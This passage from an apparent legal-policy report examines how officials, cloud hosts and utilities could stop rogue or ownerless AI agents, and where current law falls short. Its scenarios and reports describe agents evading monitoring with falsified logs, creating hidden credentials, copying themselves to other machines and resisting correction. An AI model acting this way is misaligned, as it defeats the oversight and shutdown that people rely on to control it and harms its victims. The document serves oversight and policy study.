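None of these laws provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and intervening at one may leave the agent working through another. For instance, if the model stops responding, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.

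Perez would require whoever controls each of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there, under a plan agreed before the agent is deployed. The government could then issue emergency orders to cloud companies and others that control the infrastructure. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short period unless officials showed it was still necessary. It would set the conditions for restarting and specify who could certify that the agent met them. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate those terms while its models were offline.

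He would have the system verify every stop command so that an impostor could not shut down a legitimate agent. He would also give independent evaluators a legal right to inspect models and the developer's test results, because the developer, which knows the most about its model, has the most to lose if somebody stops it.

Perez expects some stops to fail anyway. For particularly risky actions, he suggests a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank, for example, could hold a large transfer before completing it. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service while an AI system was down.

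The power to give orders to infrastructure companies is the most useful of these proposals against an ownerless agent running an open-weight model, because it does not require finding whoever launched the agent.

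## Asking hosts, networks and utilities to cut an agent off: the Brown University scenario

A cloud company can usually switch off an agent on its own machines without a government order, because its contract with the customer allows it. This is the easiest legal route.

### What the host's contract allows

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last revised its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. It can suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use:

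- poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else
- could harm its systems or other customers'
- could expose the company or anyone else to liability
- could be fraudulent.

AWS doesn't have to show that anybody broke the law, so it avoids the problem of human intent that makes botnet warrants awkward to use against an agent acting on its own. Its acceptable use policy also forbids customers to violate the security of any network or computer, and AWS can disable any resource that breaks this rule.

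AWS can also suspend an account if the customer has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or is being dissolved. If the business behind the bookkeeping agent had closed, AWS could suspend the account for that reason alone, even if the agent was still only keeping the books. A missing owner would not be enough to get a warrant.

Google Cloud shuts down a customer's running programs when it suspends a project for violating its terms. In October 2024 it added a suspension clause headed "Generative AI Safety and Abuse".

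AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer pays and breaks no rule. The escaped model in the online debate, which runs an honest small business from a rented server, could lose its server this way. But the notice might go to an address that the agent controls, and a month is plenty of time to rent another server. After this kind of termination, AWS also keeps the customer's files for another 30 days, and a customer who has paid can retrieve them.

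AWS's customer contract lets it terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official who has no power to order a shutdown can therefore still ask for one, and AWS could agree without breaching the contract. But AWS promises not to disclose customers' files unless the law or a binding order requires it, so the same official might need a warrant to examine the agent.

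An agent that opened the account by itself would have even less protection. The AWS agreement requires a customer who can lawfully make contracts, and software can't, so there may be no contract for AWS to break.

None of this obliges AWS to act. AWS may not know the agent is there, because it also promises not to look at customers' files except to run the service or comply with the law. Even a host that knows about the agent may insist on a court order first, as Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say American providers did with botnets.

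### Six places to stop an agent

If nobody acts voluntarily, people often suggest cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published through Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

They treat a power cut as the last rung on a ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

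| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | The developer or the company deploying it | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
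| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, and the data centre's operator | Officials must reach many companies without missing a connection, using legal powers that are unsuitable, untested or both |
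| 6. Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

There is already some evidence of the first two failures. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have used credentials their operators didn't know about. OpenAI's agents used such credentials in July.

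Cutting the power becomes relevant only if the earlier responses have failed. The developer may be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The agent may have turned the company's own monitoring and credentials against it. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control. On the last point, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' published safety frameworks did not share a consistent approach to escalating risks.

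Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could easily happen together. A capable agent might deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or feed them false records so that they see no reason to order one. This is plausible, but it assumes the agent is trying to avoid being stopped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records, yet OpenAI still shut them down once it traced the attack.

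### The agent in the leased data centre

The white paper describes a hypothetical, moderately dangerous agent on servers that investigators can identify. The scenario is deliberately less severe than a threat to civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might ignore the legal obstacles.

A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model whose weights are not public and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where several companies keep or rent computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates extra credentials for itself through the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than its victims can respond. Meanwhile,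 it sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The original developer can't stop the agent. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the servers, so the agent would keep running even if the developer cancelled the licence.

The firm could stop the agent if it believed there was a problem, and so could the data centre's operator. Colgan and colleagues think that if neither does so voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

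No court has heard such a case, but on this report's analysis, a hospital would not need a new kind of lawsuit to have the agent stopped. Because a firm owns the agent, the hospital could sue that firm by name, whereas with an ownerless agent it would have to sue an unknown "John Doe". A negligence claim would not require proof that anyone at the firm meant to break into the hospital. The judge could issue a temporary restraining order telling the firm to stop the agent, and use the All Writs Act to order the data centre's operator to help.

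Prosecutors might also get an ordinary search warrant for the leased servers, at least while the disguised payments looked like extortion by a human.

The falsified logs would make the lawsuit harder, because the firm might honestly tell the judge that its agent had done nothing and produce records to support this. The hospital would need evidence from its own network, or from other victims, that linked the attack to the firm's servers. With that evidence, it might get a court order quickly, as Microsoft did in the Waledac case after preparing its evidence beforehand.

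The *AI Kill Switch Act* would be of little use in this scenario. The developer may be large enough to receive an order under the bill, but it can't switch off the firm's copy. The firm and the data centre's operator can, but they probably wouldn't be covered entities under the bill. This supports the white paper's criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

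### Finding the servers, and the generators behind them

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

An agent is harder to locate than the site where a developer trained its model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can shut it down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the capacity for a worldwide halt. They judged that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres without any technical breakthrough. They considered chips that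 securely report their own location much further off, and put them in a category for technology that lacks even working prototypes.

But a register of chips would only show where an agent might be running. Investigators would still need network records or a customer's billing details to find the right building, and the white paper's scenario assumes they have already found it.

Backup power is a more basic problem. Data centres have batteries and generators so that a fault on the grid doesn't interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

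The operator controls those generators. If the operator is willing to leave them off, it could switch off the firm's servers instead, without involving the utility. Otherwise, the generators will start and the agent will keep running until the fuel runs out. An outside power cut therefore works best when officers are already at the site or the operator is already under a court order, and by then there is usually a better option.

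Disconnecting a whole data centre would also harm everybody else using the building. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares disconnecting one chip with disconnecting an entire data centre. It advises officials to establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. In the leased data centre, the least disruptive measure would probably be to turn off the firm's own servers.

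Disconnecting a very large site could also affect the grid. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) used the sudden loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia to argue for stronger reliability rules. Even if the law allowed an emergency shutdown, it would need some coordination with the grid operator.

### Emergency powers for wars and blackouts

The most obvious emergency power for cutting off an agent's network access without going to court is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. An agent extorting hospitals would not normally justify such a proclamation unless a foreign state was behind it. No president has used section 706 to disconnect part of the internet, so it is also unclear how the courts would apply it to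 modern networks.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act exists mainly to maintain the electricity supply. In wartime, or in an emergency caused by a power shortage or "other causes", it lets the Energy Department order "temporary connections of facilities" and direct companies to generate or deliver electricity. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news outlet, reported that the department had generally used these orders to let power plants run as much as possible during heat waves and cold snaps.

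The department has stretched this power before. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used it to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants, although it was designed for wars and sudden emergencies. A future administration might argue that a dangerous agent is one of the "other causes", and that the power to direct the delivery of electricity includes the power to withhold it from one customer. The argument would be new, and the data centre's owner could challenge it in court.

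Recent emergency orders affect data centres but would not stop an agent running in one. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government authorised a power distributor to move large customers onto their backup supplies if necessary. This relieves the grid while the computers keep running.

Grid operators have little authority of their own. PJM, the largest in the United States, proposed in August that data centres should have to use their generators when supplies run dangerously low. It acknowledged that it could not currently cut power to data centres without others' cooperation, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. In October federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as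 Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

Texas has gone further. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that a state law allows the grid operator to cut power to data centres in an emergency. Lawmakers wrote it for electricity shortages, to prevent a repeat of the 2021 winter blackouts. It would probably not apply if Texas had plenty of electricity when an agent got loose.

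Section 215A of the Federal Power Act comes closer to addressing the danger an agent might pose. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect the grid. The grounds for a declaration include a "malicious act using electronic communication" that threatens the grid's reliability. An agent's attack on utilities might qualify, although a lawyer could argue that software acting without human direction can't be malicious. The section wouldn't cover an attack on hospitals alone, however much harm it did.

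### If the agent moves first

All of this assumes that the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers before people detect it and issue an order. The delay in getting a court order makes it more likely that the agent will spread first, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out.

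How easily an agent can move depends partly on what it needs to take with it. A leading model is a very large file that runs only on powerful processors, so the firm's fine-tuned model might be hard to set up elsewhere. The program that directs the model and uses its output is much smaller. In the white paper's scenario, the agent could copy that program to an ordinary computer at one of the organisations it had broken into and connect it to a different commercial model. Cutting power to the leased data centre would then stop the fine-tuned model, but the break-ins would continue from that computer.

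Companies that sell the agent a new server or model account could act faster than a court, because their contracts may let them suspend service immediately. But they would have to recognise the new customer as the same agent, which would be difficult if it had signed up with a hospital's credentials.

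## Who is liable when the wrong system is disabled: the No-IP seizure of 2014

On 30 June 2014 Microsoft took control of 23 internet domains to stop two families of malware, and cut off many people who had nothing to do with either. The domains belonged to Vitalwerks, a Nevada company that does business as No-IP.

The numeric address of a home internet connection often changes. No-IP gives each customer a hostname, a fixed name that leads to the current address of the customer's computer. People use these hostnames to reach security cameras or fix a relative's computer remotely. Criminals used them so that infected computers could always find the control server.

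Microsoft had sued under seal on 19 June. It accused a Kuwaiti and an Algerian of creating the malware and No-IP of letting them use its service. The company's reasons, according to *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014), were that it had detected the malware more than 7.4 million times in a year and that No-IP had not done enough despite numerous reports of abuse from security researchers.

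On 26 June a federal judge in Nevada granted an ex parte restraining order that put Microsoft in charge of directing traffic for all 23 domains. Microsoft was supposed to divert requests for about 18,400 malicious hostnames to a sinkhole and let everything else through.

Most of the lawful traffic didn't get through. A No-IP manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that about four million hostnames were offline, and that only a little over 2,000 of the hostnames on Microsoft's list were still active. No-IP (2014) later said that nearly five million hostnames and 1.8 million customers had been affected. Microsoft gave no total in its public statement, acknowledging only that "a number of" customers had lost service because of a "technical error".

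*No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last users didn't get their service back for nearly a week. One customer couldn't check the cameras that let his elderly father live fairly independently. A game that a student had just published stopped working, and angry users gave it poor ratings.

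Microsoft and No-IP settled on 9 July. Microsoft said No-IP had not knowingly been involved, and the companies agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently. The Register (2014) reported that the settlement was confidential and that Microsoft had dropped its case against No-IP. The joint statement expressed regret to customers but did not mention compensation. Microsoft eventually won $750,000 from the two men, according to Courthouse News.

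The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the seizure "99.6% overbroad" because Microsoft had no complaint about 99.6% of the hostnames it disabled. EFF largely blamed the secrecy of the case. No-IP says it first heard of Microsoft's concerns when someone handed its chief executive the court order at his door at 7 a.m. on 30 June. Microsoft had argued that the criminals would move if warned. EFF replied that this justified keeping the case secret from the criminals, but not from No-IP.

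A lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side present has a heightened duty of candour. Microsoft told the court that it would let traffic through to No-IP's other hostnames, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". Had No-IP been there, it could easily have told the court that they existed. It might also have warned that Microsoft's servers would not cope with the traffic, which EFF thinks is what went wrong.

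EFF is right about this, and the settlement supports its view, since Microsoft concluded that No-IP was innocent. In a case against an AI agent, the cloud company hosting it would often be in No-IP's position. A judge could hear from that company while keeping the hearing secret from the agent.

### What the injunction bond covers

A company that obtains a restraining order or preliminary injunction must normally provide security, usually a bond, to compensate any party the court later finds was wrongfully restrained. Rule 65 leaves the amount to the judge. In Microsoft's botnet cases it was between $50,000 and $250,000, which Lubin and Marinotti call "absurdly low". Even $250,000 would have come to about 14 cents for each No-IP customer.

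No-IP's customers probably couldn't have claimed the bond, because the rule governing it protects a "party" and they were not parties to the lawsuit. No-IP was a party, but it settled before any court had found the order wrongful. Courts also generally limit recovery to the amount of the bond unless the plaintiff acted in bad faith.

Customers could have tried suing Microsoft for negligence. Microsoft would have cited its court order, but the order did not permit an outage, since Microsoft was meant to let lawful traffic through. A bigger difficulty is that American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the plaintiff had no dealings with the defendant.

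When the government is the plaintiff, as it was against Coreflood, there is no bond at all, because Rule 65 exempts the United States.

Congress has written a more generous rule for trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, have officers seize stolen secrets without warning the person who holds them. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the company that asked for it, and the bond does not limit what third parties can recover. A similar rule for orders against AI agents would give plaintiffs a strong reason to look for innocent users before they file. It would probably also discourage some worthwhile cases, which are already expensive to bring.

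### When the police make the mistake

Lubin and Marinotti repeat a question that the legal scholar Scott Shackelford asked about the Exchange server operation: what if the FBI had damaged the computers it was cleaning? The question remains hypothetical because the FBI's operations have apparently done no harm. Deleting a web shell also takes away nothing the computer's owner needs. But an AI agent that officers wrongly classify as rogue may be halfway through running a company's payroll, and stopping it would do damage even if the deletion worked perfectly.

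The owner could not easily sue under the CFAA, which exempts lawfully authorised law enforcement activity. The exemption covers state and local police as well as the FBI, but not foreign police. If officers altered a computer that their warrant didn't cover, the owner could argue that the activity was not lawfully authorised. The exemption does not block claims under other laws.

Government immunity limits those claims, because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but not for "discretionary" acts, which are roughly decisions that involve a judgement about public policy. The FBI's decision to delete a program instead of warning its owner would almost certainly qualify as discretionary. A technician's mistake in typing a server address would be harder to defend on that ground. Officials also have no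 discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory rule, and an owner could argue that the limits in a warrant are such a rule.

The law is unsettled even for physical raids. In 2017 FBI agents in Atlanta broke into the wrong house, and the family sued. The Supreme Court revived the lawsuit in *Martin v. United States* in 2025, but told the appeals court to reconsider whether the exception for discretionary acts barred the claims.

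The Tort Claims Act also excludes many claims about property that officers are holding. This exclusion could block a claim by a business whose files happened to be on a seized server.

An owner might instead rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have often refused to apply this to law enforcement. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the government had seized more than $150,000 worth of prescription drugs as evidence against someone else, and the drugs expired while officials held them. The Federal Circuit accepted that the owner was innocent but awarded nothing, because the government had seized the drugs to enforce criminal law and not for public use in the constitutional sense.

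On that reasoning, a company that lost a month's work while the FBI held its agent's server would also get no compensation. But the law is not entirely settled. In 2024 two Supreme Court justices said the court had yet to answer the important question of how the clause applies when police destroy innocent people's property.

### Defenders who enter somebody else's computer

The CFAA has no exception for private defenders, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* concludes that the act's provisions against hacking ostensibly make hacking back a crime as well. But Stener (2026) notes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that there has never been a federal prosecution for it, so nobody has tested the point at trial.

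A company that disabled the wrong computer could also expect a civil suit. If its mistake met the CFAA's conditions for a lawsuit, the owner could recover the cost of investigating and restoring the system, as well as the revenue lost while it was down. The company's belief that the computer belonged to the attacker would not help it much, because entering the attacker's computer would have been unauthorised too.

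Someone who deletes an agent while it is attacking a hospital may have a defence of necessity. In tort law, a person can sometimes damage another's property to prevent a greater harm, but usually has to pay for the damage. For federal crimes, the Supreme Court has questioned whether judges can recognise a necessity defence that Congress did not write into the statute.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". But its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner hasn't consented (U.S. Code, 2024), and hacking back generally does at least one of these things.

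The Act applies rather well to AI agents on a company's own network. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security, so a defender doesn't have to show that a human intended anything. However, an agent that has only broken a website's consumer terms of service is not a threat under the Act.

The Act was still in force on 8 December 2026 but was due to expire three days later. Congress originally passed it for ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November and lapsed again for several days early in 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). Since the end of September 2026, another temporary extension has kept it in force. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta,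 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would briefly extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The Act's expiry would matter less for disabling agents than for sharing information about them. Its specific protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and information sharing but not defensive measures, so hacking back would be just as risky as before.

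### Hosts that switch off the wrong customer

Suppose a cloud company shuts down an agent it thinks is rogue, and the agent turns out to have been doing what a customer wanted. The customer's obvious claim is for breach of contract. But AWS, for example, may suspend an account when it "reasonably determines" there is a security risk, so an honest mistake after a proper check might not be a breach. Cloud contracts also commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year.

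People who relied on the agent but had no contract with the cloud company hosting it would be worse off. If the agent handled appointments for a clinic's patients, the patients would have no contract claim against the company, and if they sued for negligence, they would face the same reluctance from courts to compensate strangers for financial loss.

The host may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects a provider from liability when it acts "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". In 2009 an appeals court applied a neighbouring provision to a security company that had blocked another firm's software as malicious. Ten years later the same court held that the law does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons.

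No court has decided whether a running agent is "material" or whether stopping it counts as restricting access to it. A host that blocked an agent's messages would have a better argument than one that deleted the agent's files.

Hosts also have to consider their liability if they leave a dangerous agent running. Microsoft claimed that No-IP was negligent because it didn't require users' real names, addresses and telephone numbers, publish them in a database, or use a "web reputation" service to identify bad actors. EFF replied that the law required none of this and that Microsoft's theory would make almost every free network service negligent. The settlement left the question undecided.

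If courts accepted such a duty, hosts would have good reason to switch off any agent that looked suspicious. A wrongly suspended customer might recover a year's fees at most, while a hospital that a rogue agent had attacked could claim far more.

### May a developer delete its own escaped model?

If a developer's model copies itself onto a stranger's computer, the developer probably cannot legally delete the copy without the computer owner's consent, though no court has ruled on the question.

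Owning the model does not give the developer a right to enter the machine. Deleting a program counts as damage under the CFAA, whoever owns the program. The offence is damaging a protected computer without authorisation, and that authorisation must come from whoever controls the computer, so it would not be enough for the developer to argue that it had authorised the deletion of its own property. Logging in to find the copy could be a separate offence.

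The nearest comparison in older law is a trespass rule that sometimes lets people go onto a neighbour's land to collect goods that ended up there, provided they behave reasonably and pay for any harm. They lose that right if their own carelessness put the goods there. Even if a court extended the rule to computers, a developer whose containment had failed would have trouble using it.

The developer has several lawful options. It can cut off any copy that still depends on its own servers, and it can ask the computer's owner or host to delete the rest. With the owner's written consent, it can delete them itself. It could also build an off switch into the model and have customers accept it in their licences, but a licence would not bind anyone who never signed it.

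A trade secret seizure would rarely work. The court must find that the owner of the property to be searched took the secret by improper means or conspired to do so, and someone whose computer the model broke into did neither.

Mistakes are also likely when disabling rogue AI agents. A developer scanning for escaped copies could easily mistake a customer's licensed and modified copy for one of them, and delete months of the customer's work. The CFAA does not allow lawsuits over the "negligent design" of software, so the developer might argue that a badly written clean-up tool was to blame. That defence looks weak, because the customer would be suing over the developer's deliberate command to delete the model.

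### Should private companies be allowed to strike back?

Supporters of hacking back start by arguing that law enforcement does too little to help victims. Stener describes American law enforcement as under-resourced and overburdened, which leaves many ransomware victims to pay or hope their backups work. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) points out that private companies hold the vast majority of the world's online infrastructure, yet the law stops them from using it to fight back. The argument is stronger for AI agents, which can move to a new server before a victim finishes reporting the attack to the police.

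Opponents of hacking back worry most about hitting the wrong target, such as the innocent Modal customer whose application the agents used to attack Hugging Face. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have allowed some hacking back. Stener reports that it stalled in committee in 2017 and 2019 because of concerns about identifying the attacker, foreign relations and legal immunity.

Under Stener's alternative, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security would supervise government-vetted security companies acting for victims. Congress would not need to amend the CFAA. She argues that the companies' work would fall under the Act's exception for law enforcement activity, and cites two recent district court decisions in support. The exception refers to the activity "of a law enforcement agency", so the argument should be stronger the more closely officials direct the work.

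On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorise vetted companies to conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against suspected foreign criminal hacking groups, under federal oversight. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings that such operations could escalate or hit the wrong people. According to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026), CNN called the participants "cyber privateers", after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) observed that the programme raises new questions for the companies that join.

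The memorandum does not give victims a general right to hack back. An ownerless agent is not a foreign criminal group, although a company might reasonably mistake it for one in the first few days.

The No-IP seizure is good evidence against giving companies more freedom to act on their own. Microsoft had a judge's approval, ample resources and several years' experience of takedowns, and it still disabled more than 200 lawful hostnames for every malicious one on its list. A company acting alone would have had even less reason to look for innocent users. Seymour's proposal, published by CSIS, is for a fast, specialised court that would keep a judge involved and let companies act without breaking the CFAA.

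Using supervised contractors is easier to defend than letting victims act alone, but it would make compensation harder to get. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for the negligence of independent contractors. A contractor can often defend itself by showing that it followed the government's lawful instructions. A business whose agent was disabled by mistake could therefore have no claim against either, unless the programme's rules or the contracts required someone to compensate it.

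## Which definition of rogue opens which legal power

Who may disable a program depends mostly on whose machine it runs on and whether a human can be suspected of a crime. The table compares the main cases and powers on both points.

| Case or power | Who acts | Legal ground | Human suspect needed? | What they act on | Notice and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Microsoft | Restraining order in a civil suit | Yes, but unnamed | Domain names | Notice after the order; default judgment |
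| Coreflood, 2011 | Justice Department and FBI | Restraining order against fraud and interception; warrants for servers | Yes, but unnamed | Infected computers in the US | Owners could opt out; a judge extended the order |
| No-IP, 2014 | Microsoft | Restraining order in a civil suit | Yes; Microsoft named two men | An innocent company's domains | No notice before the order; settlement |
| Exchange servers, 2021, and PlugX, 2024–25 | FBI | Remote-access warrants | Yes, but no name needed | Victims' computers | Delayed notice; judges heard only the government |
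| Emotet, 2021 | German police and partners | Criminal investigation | Yes | Infected computers in many countries | Press release; FBI alerted hosting companies |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | US Treasury | Sanctions | No, but a foreign interest in property | Software on a public blockchain | Users sued afterwards and won |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Control of its own systems | No | Its own servers | None needed |
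| Fable 5, 2026 | Commerce Department | Export controls | No | Anthropic's models | Letter to Anthropic; legal basis unpublished |
| Cloud contract | Cloud company | Customer agreement | No | Its own servers | Notice to the customer |
| Australian data disruption warrant | Federal police | Warrant | An offence, but no known offender | Computers with data linked to the offence | Judge or tribunal member first; watchdog within seven days |
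| Japanese cyber defence power | Police | Law on police duties | Probably not | Computers sending dangerous traffic | Independent commission, before or after |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* (bill) | Homeland Security | Finding of a "covered incident" | No | A large AI company's systems | Reconsideration, then an appeals court |

Whenever American officials altered strangers' computers, they had a human suspect, even if they couldn't name the person. Of the powers in the table, only Japan's seems to let officials enter a stranger's computer when no human has committed an offence.

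### One agent in four places

No court has ruled on an agent like the one in this example, so what follows is analysis. Suppose an agent earns money online, pays its own bills and has no traceable owner. It runs in four places:

- on 400 hijacked home routers in nine states
- in a rented cloud account
- on the computer of a volunteer who agreed to host it
- on a server leased by a delivery company, which uses the agent to plan its routes.

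The routers are too weak to run a large AI model, so they run a small program that sends requests to the copy in the cloud.

The FBI could seek a remote-access warrant for the routers, because the agent is running on them without permission and they are in more than five federal districts. A judge could refuse if the evidence suggests that the agent hijacked the routers without anyone telling it to, because there may then be no person who intended the break-ins, as the crime requires. Each router's owner can remove the agent without asking anybody, but few will know it is there.

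The cloud company can suspend the rented account under its contract, which would probably be the fastest measure. If it won't, officers need an ordinary search warrant. The cloud copy is answering queries from the routers, so its files probably contain evidence of the break-ins, which would help officers get the warrant. Without that connection, they would have little to put in an application about a paying customer. Even with it, they would have to persuade a judge that a human was probably behind the crime.

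The volunteer's computer isn't damaged in the legal sense, because the volunteer agreed to run the software. There is no cloud contract to enforce. The police can ask the volunteer to delete the copy. If the volunteer refuses, the police could get an ordinary warrant by showing that this copy shares money or messages with the one directing the routers. A volunteer who kept hosting the copy after learning about the break-ins might become a suspect. That could supply the human intent missing from the case, but prosecutors would have to prove what the volunteer knew. If the volunteer's copy has nothing to do with the routers, no American official has an obvious power to remove it.

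The delivery company can switch off its own server. Somebody harmed by the copy running there could sue the company by name for negligence and ask for an injunction. But if that copy only plans delivery routes, the owner of a hijacked router would struggle to connect the company with the hijacking. The company would also be an unlikely target for an order under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, since it probably doesn't earn $500 million from the technology.

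Whoever acts in these four places would also have to coordinate, because a surviving copy could rent new servers. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers had a similar problem with Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008. Their coalition was voluntary, and Perez quotes a participant who said it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Running the four tests

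The agent has no traceable owner, so it meets the ownership test, but that alone gives no American official the power to disable it. Some of its copies may count as having owners. The delivery company operates one, and Fagan would treat the volunteer as the owner of another because it is on a physical computer that only the volunteer uses.

The lack of an owner is also a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School rates agents separately on how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to somebody responsible. His "wolf" is an agent that empties a person's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner. His "fox" also has no owner but does less harm, like the agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. His "stray" once had a task and is still running. A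 law that let officials disable every ownerless agent would cover harmless strays as well as wolves.

A power based on missing ownership would therefore need new law, which would ideally also require that the agent be dangerous. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest borrowing from the law of ships. A court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay a judgment. Their example is an agent that pays its own server costs and outlives its owner. If the law gave such an agent limited personhood, a court could seize its money or order the "arrest" of its software. Unlike a ship, though, the software could be in many places at once, and someone would still have to carry out the order on each machine.

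*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two models of accountability from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human. The other makes the agent a legal person with assets to pay a judgment. Either would give a court someone to direct an order to, but the first would work only for agents whose makers had followed the rules.

The test of unintended goals is hard to apply when an agent's maker is missing, because only the person who launched it knows whether they meant it to hijack routers. The delivery company, by contrast, can tell investigators what it wanted its own copy to do. Evidence that no human intended the break-ins could also justify an order under the *AI Kill Switch Act* but defeat an application for a botnet warrant under existing law.

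Suppose a cloud company suspends an agent's account and the agent immediately opens another elsewhere. That might be resistance to shutdown, but plenty of ordinary software also moves to a backup server when the main one fails. Resistance isn't a crime in itself if no human is responsible for it, so it would not support a warrant. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would cover resistance to shutdown, but only for large companies' models.

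Resistance is also rare in the public record so far. Perez found two cases among the 1,213 incidents he studied. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers and resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both systems had well-known owners, and calling the taxi "rogue" would not have helped the police work out what powers they had.

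The test of unlawful conduct fits existing warrants best, because a judge already has to ask whether there is probable cause of a crime. Hijacking the routers meets this test, and it helps justify searching the other machines if they are linked to the hijacking. But California's definition covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it, while a federal warrant requires probable cause of an actual crime. Congress could let judges issue warrants based on California's wording, which would be a much smaller change than creating a power over all ownerless or resistant agents. Such warrants would not cover the volunteer's copy if it had no link to the hijacking and harmed nobody, which seems right.

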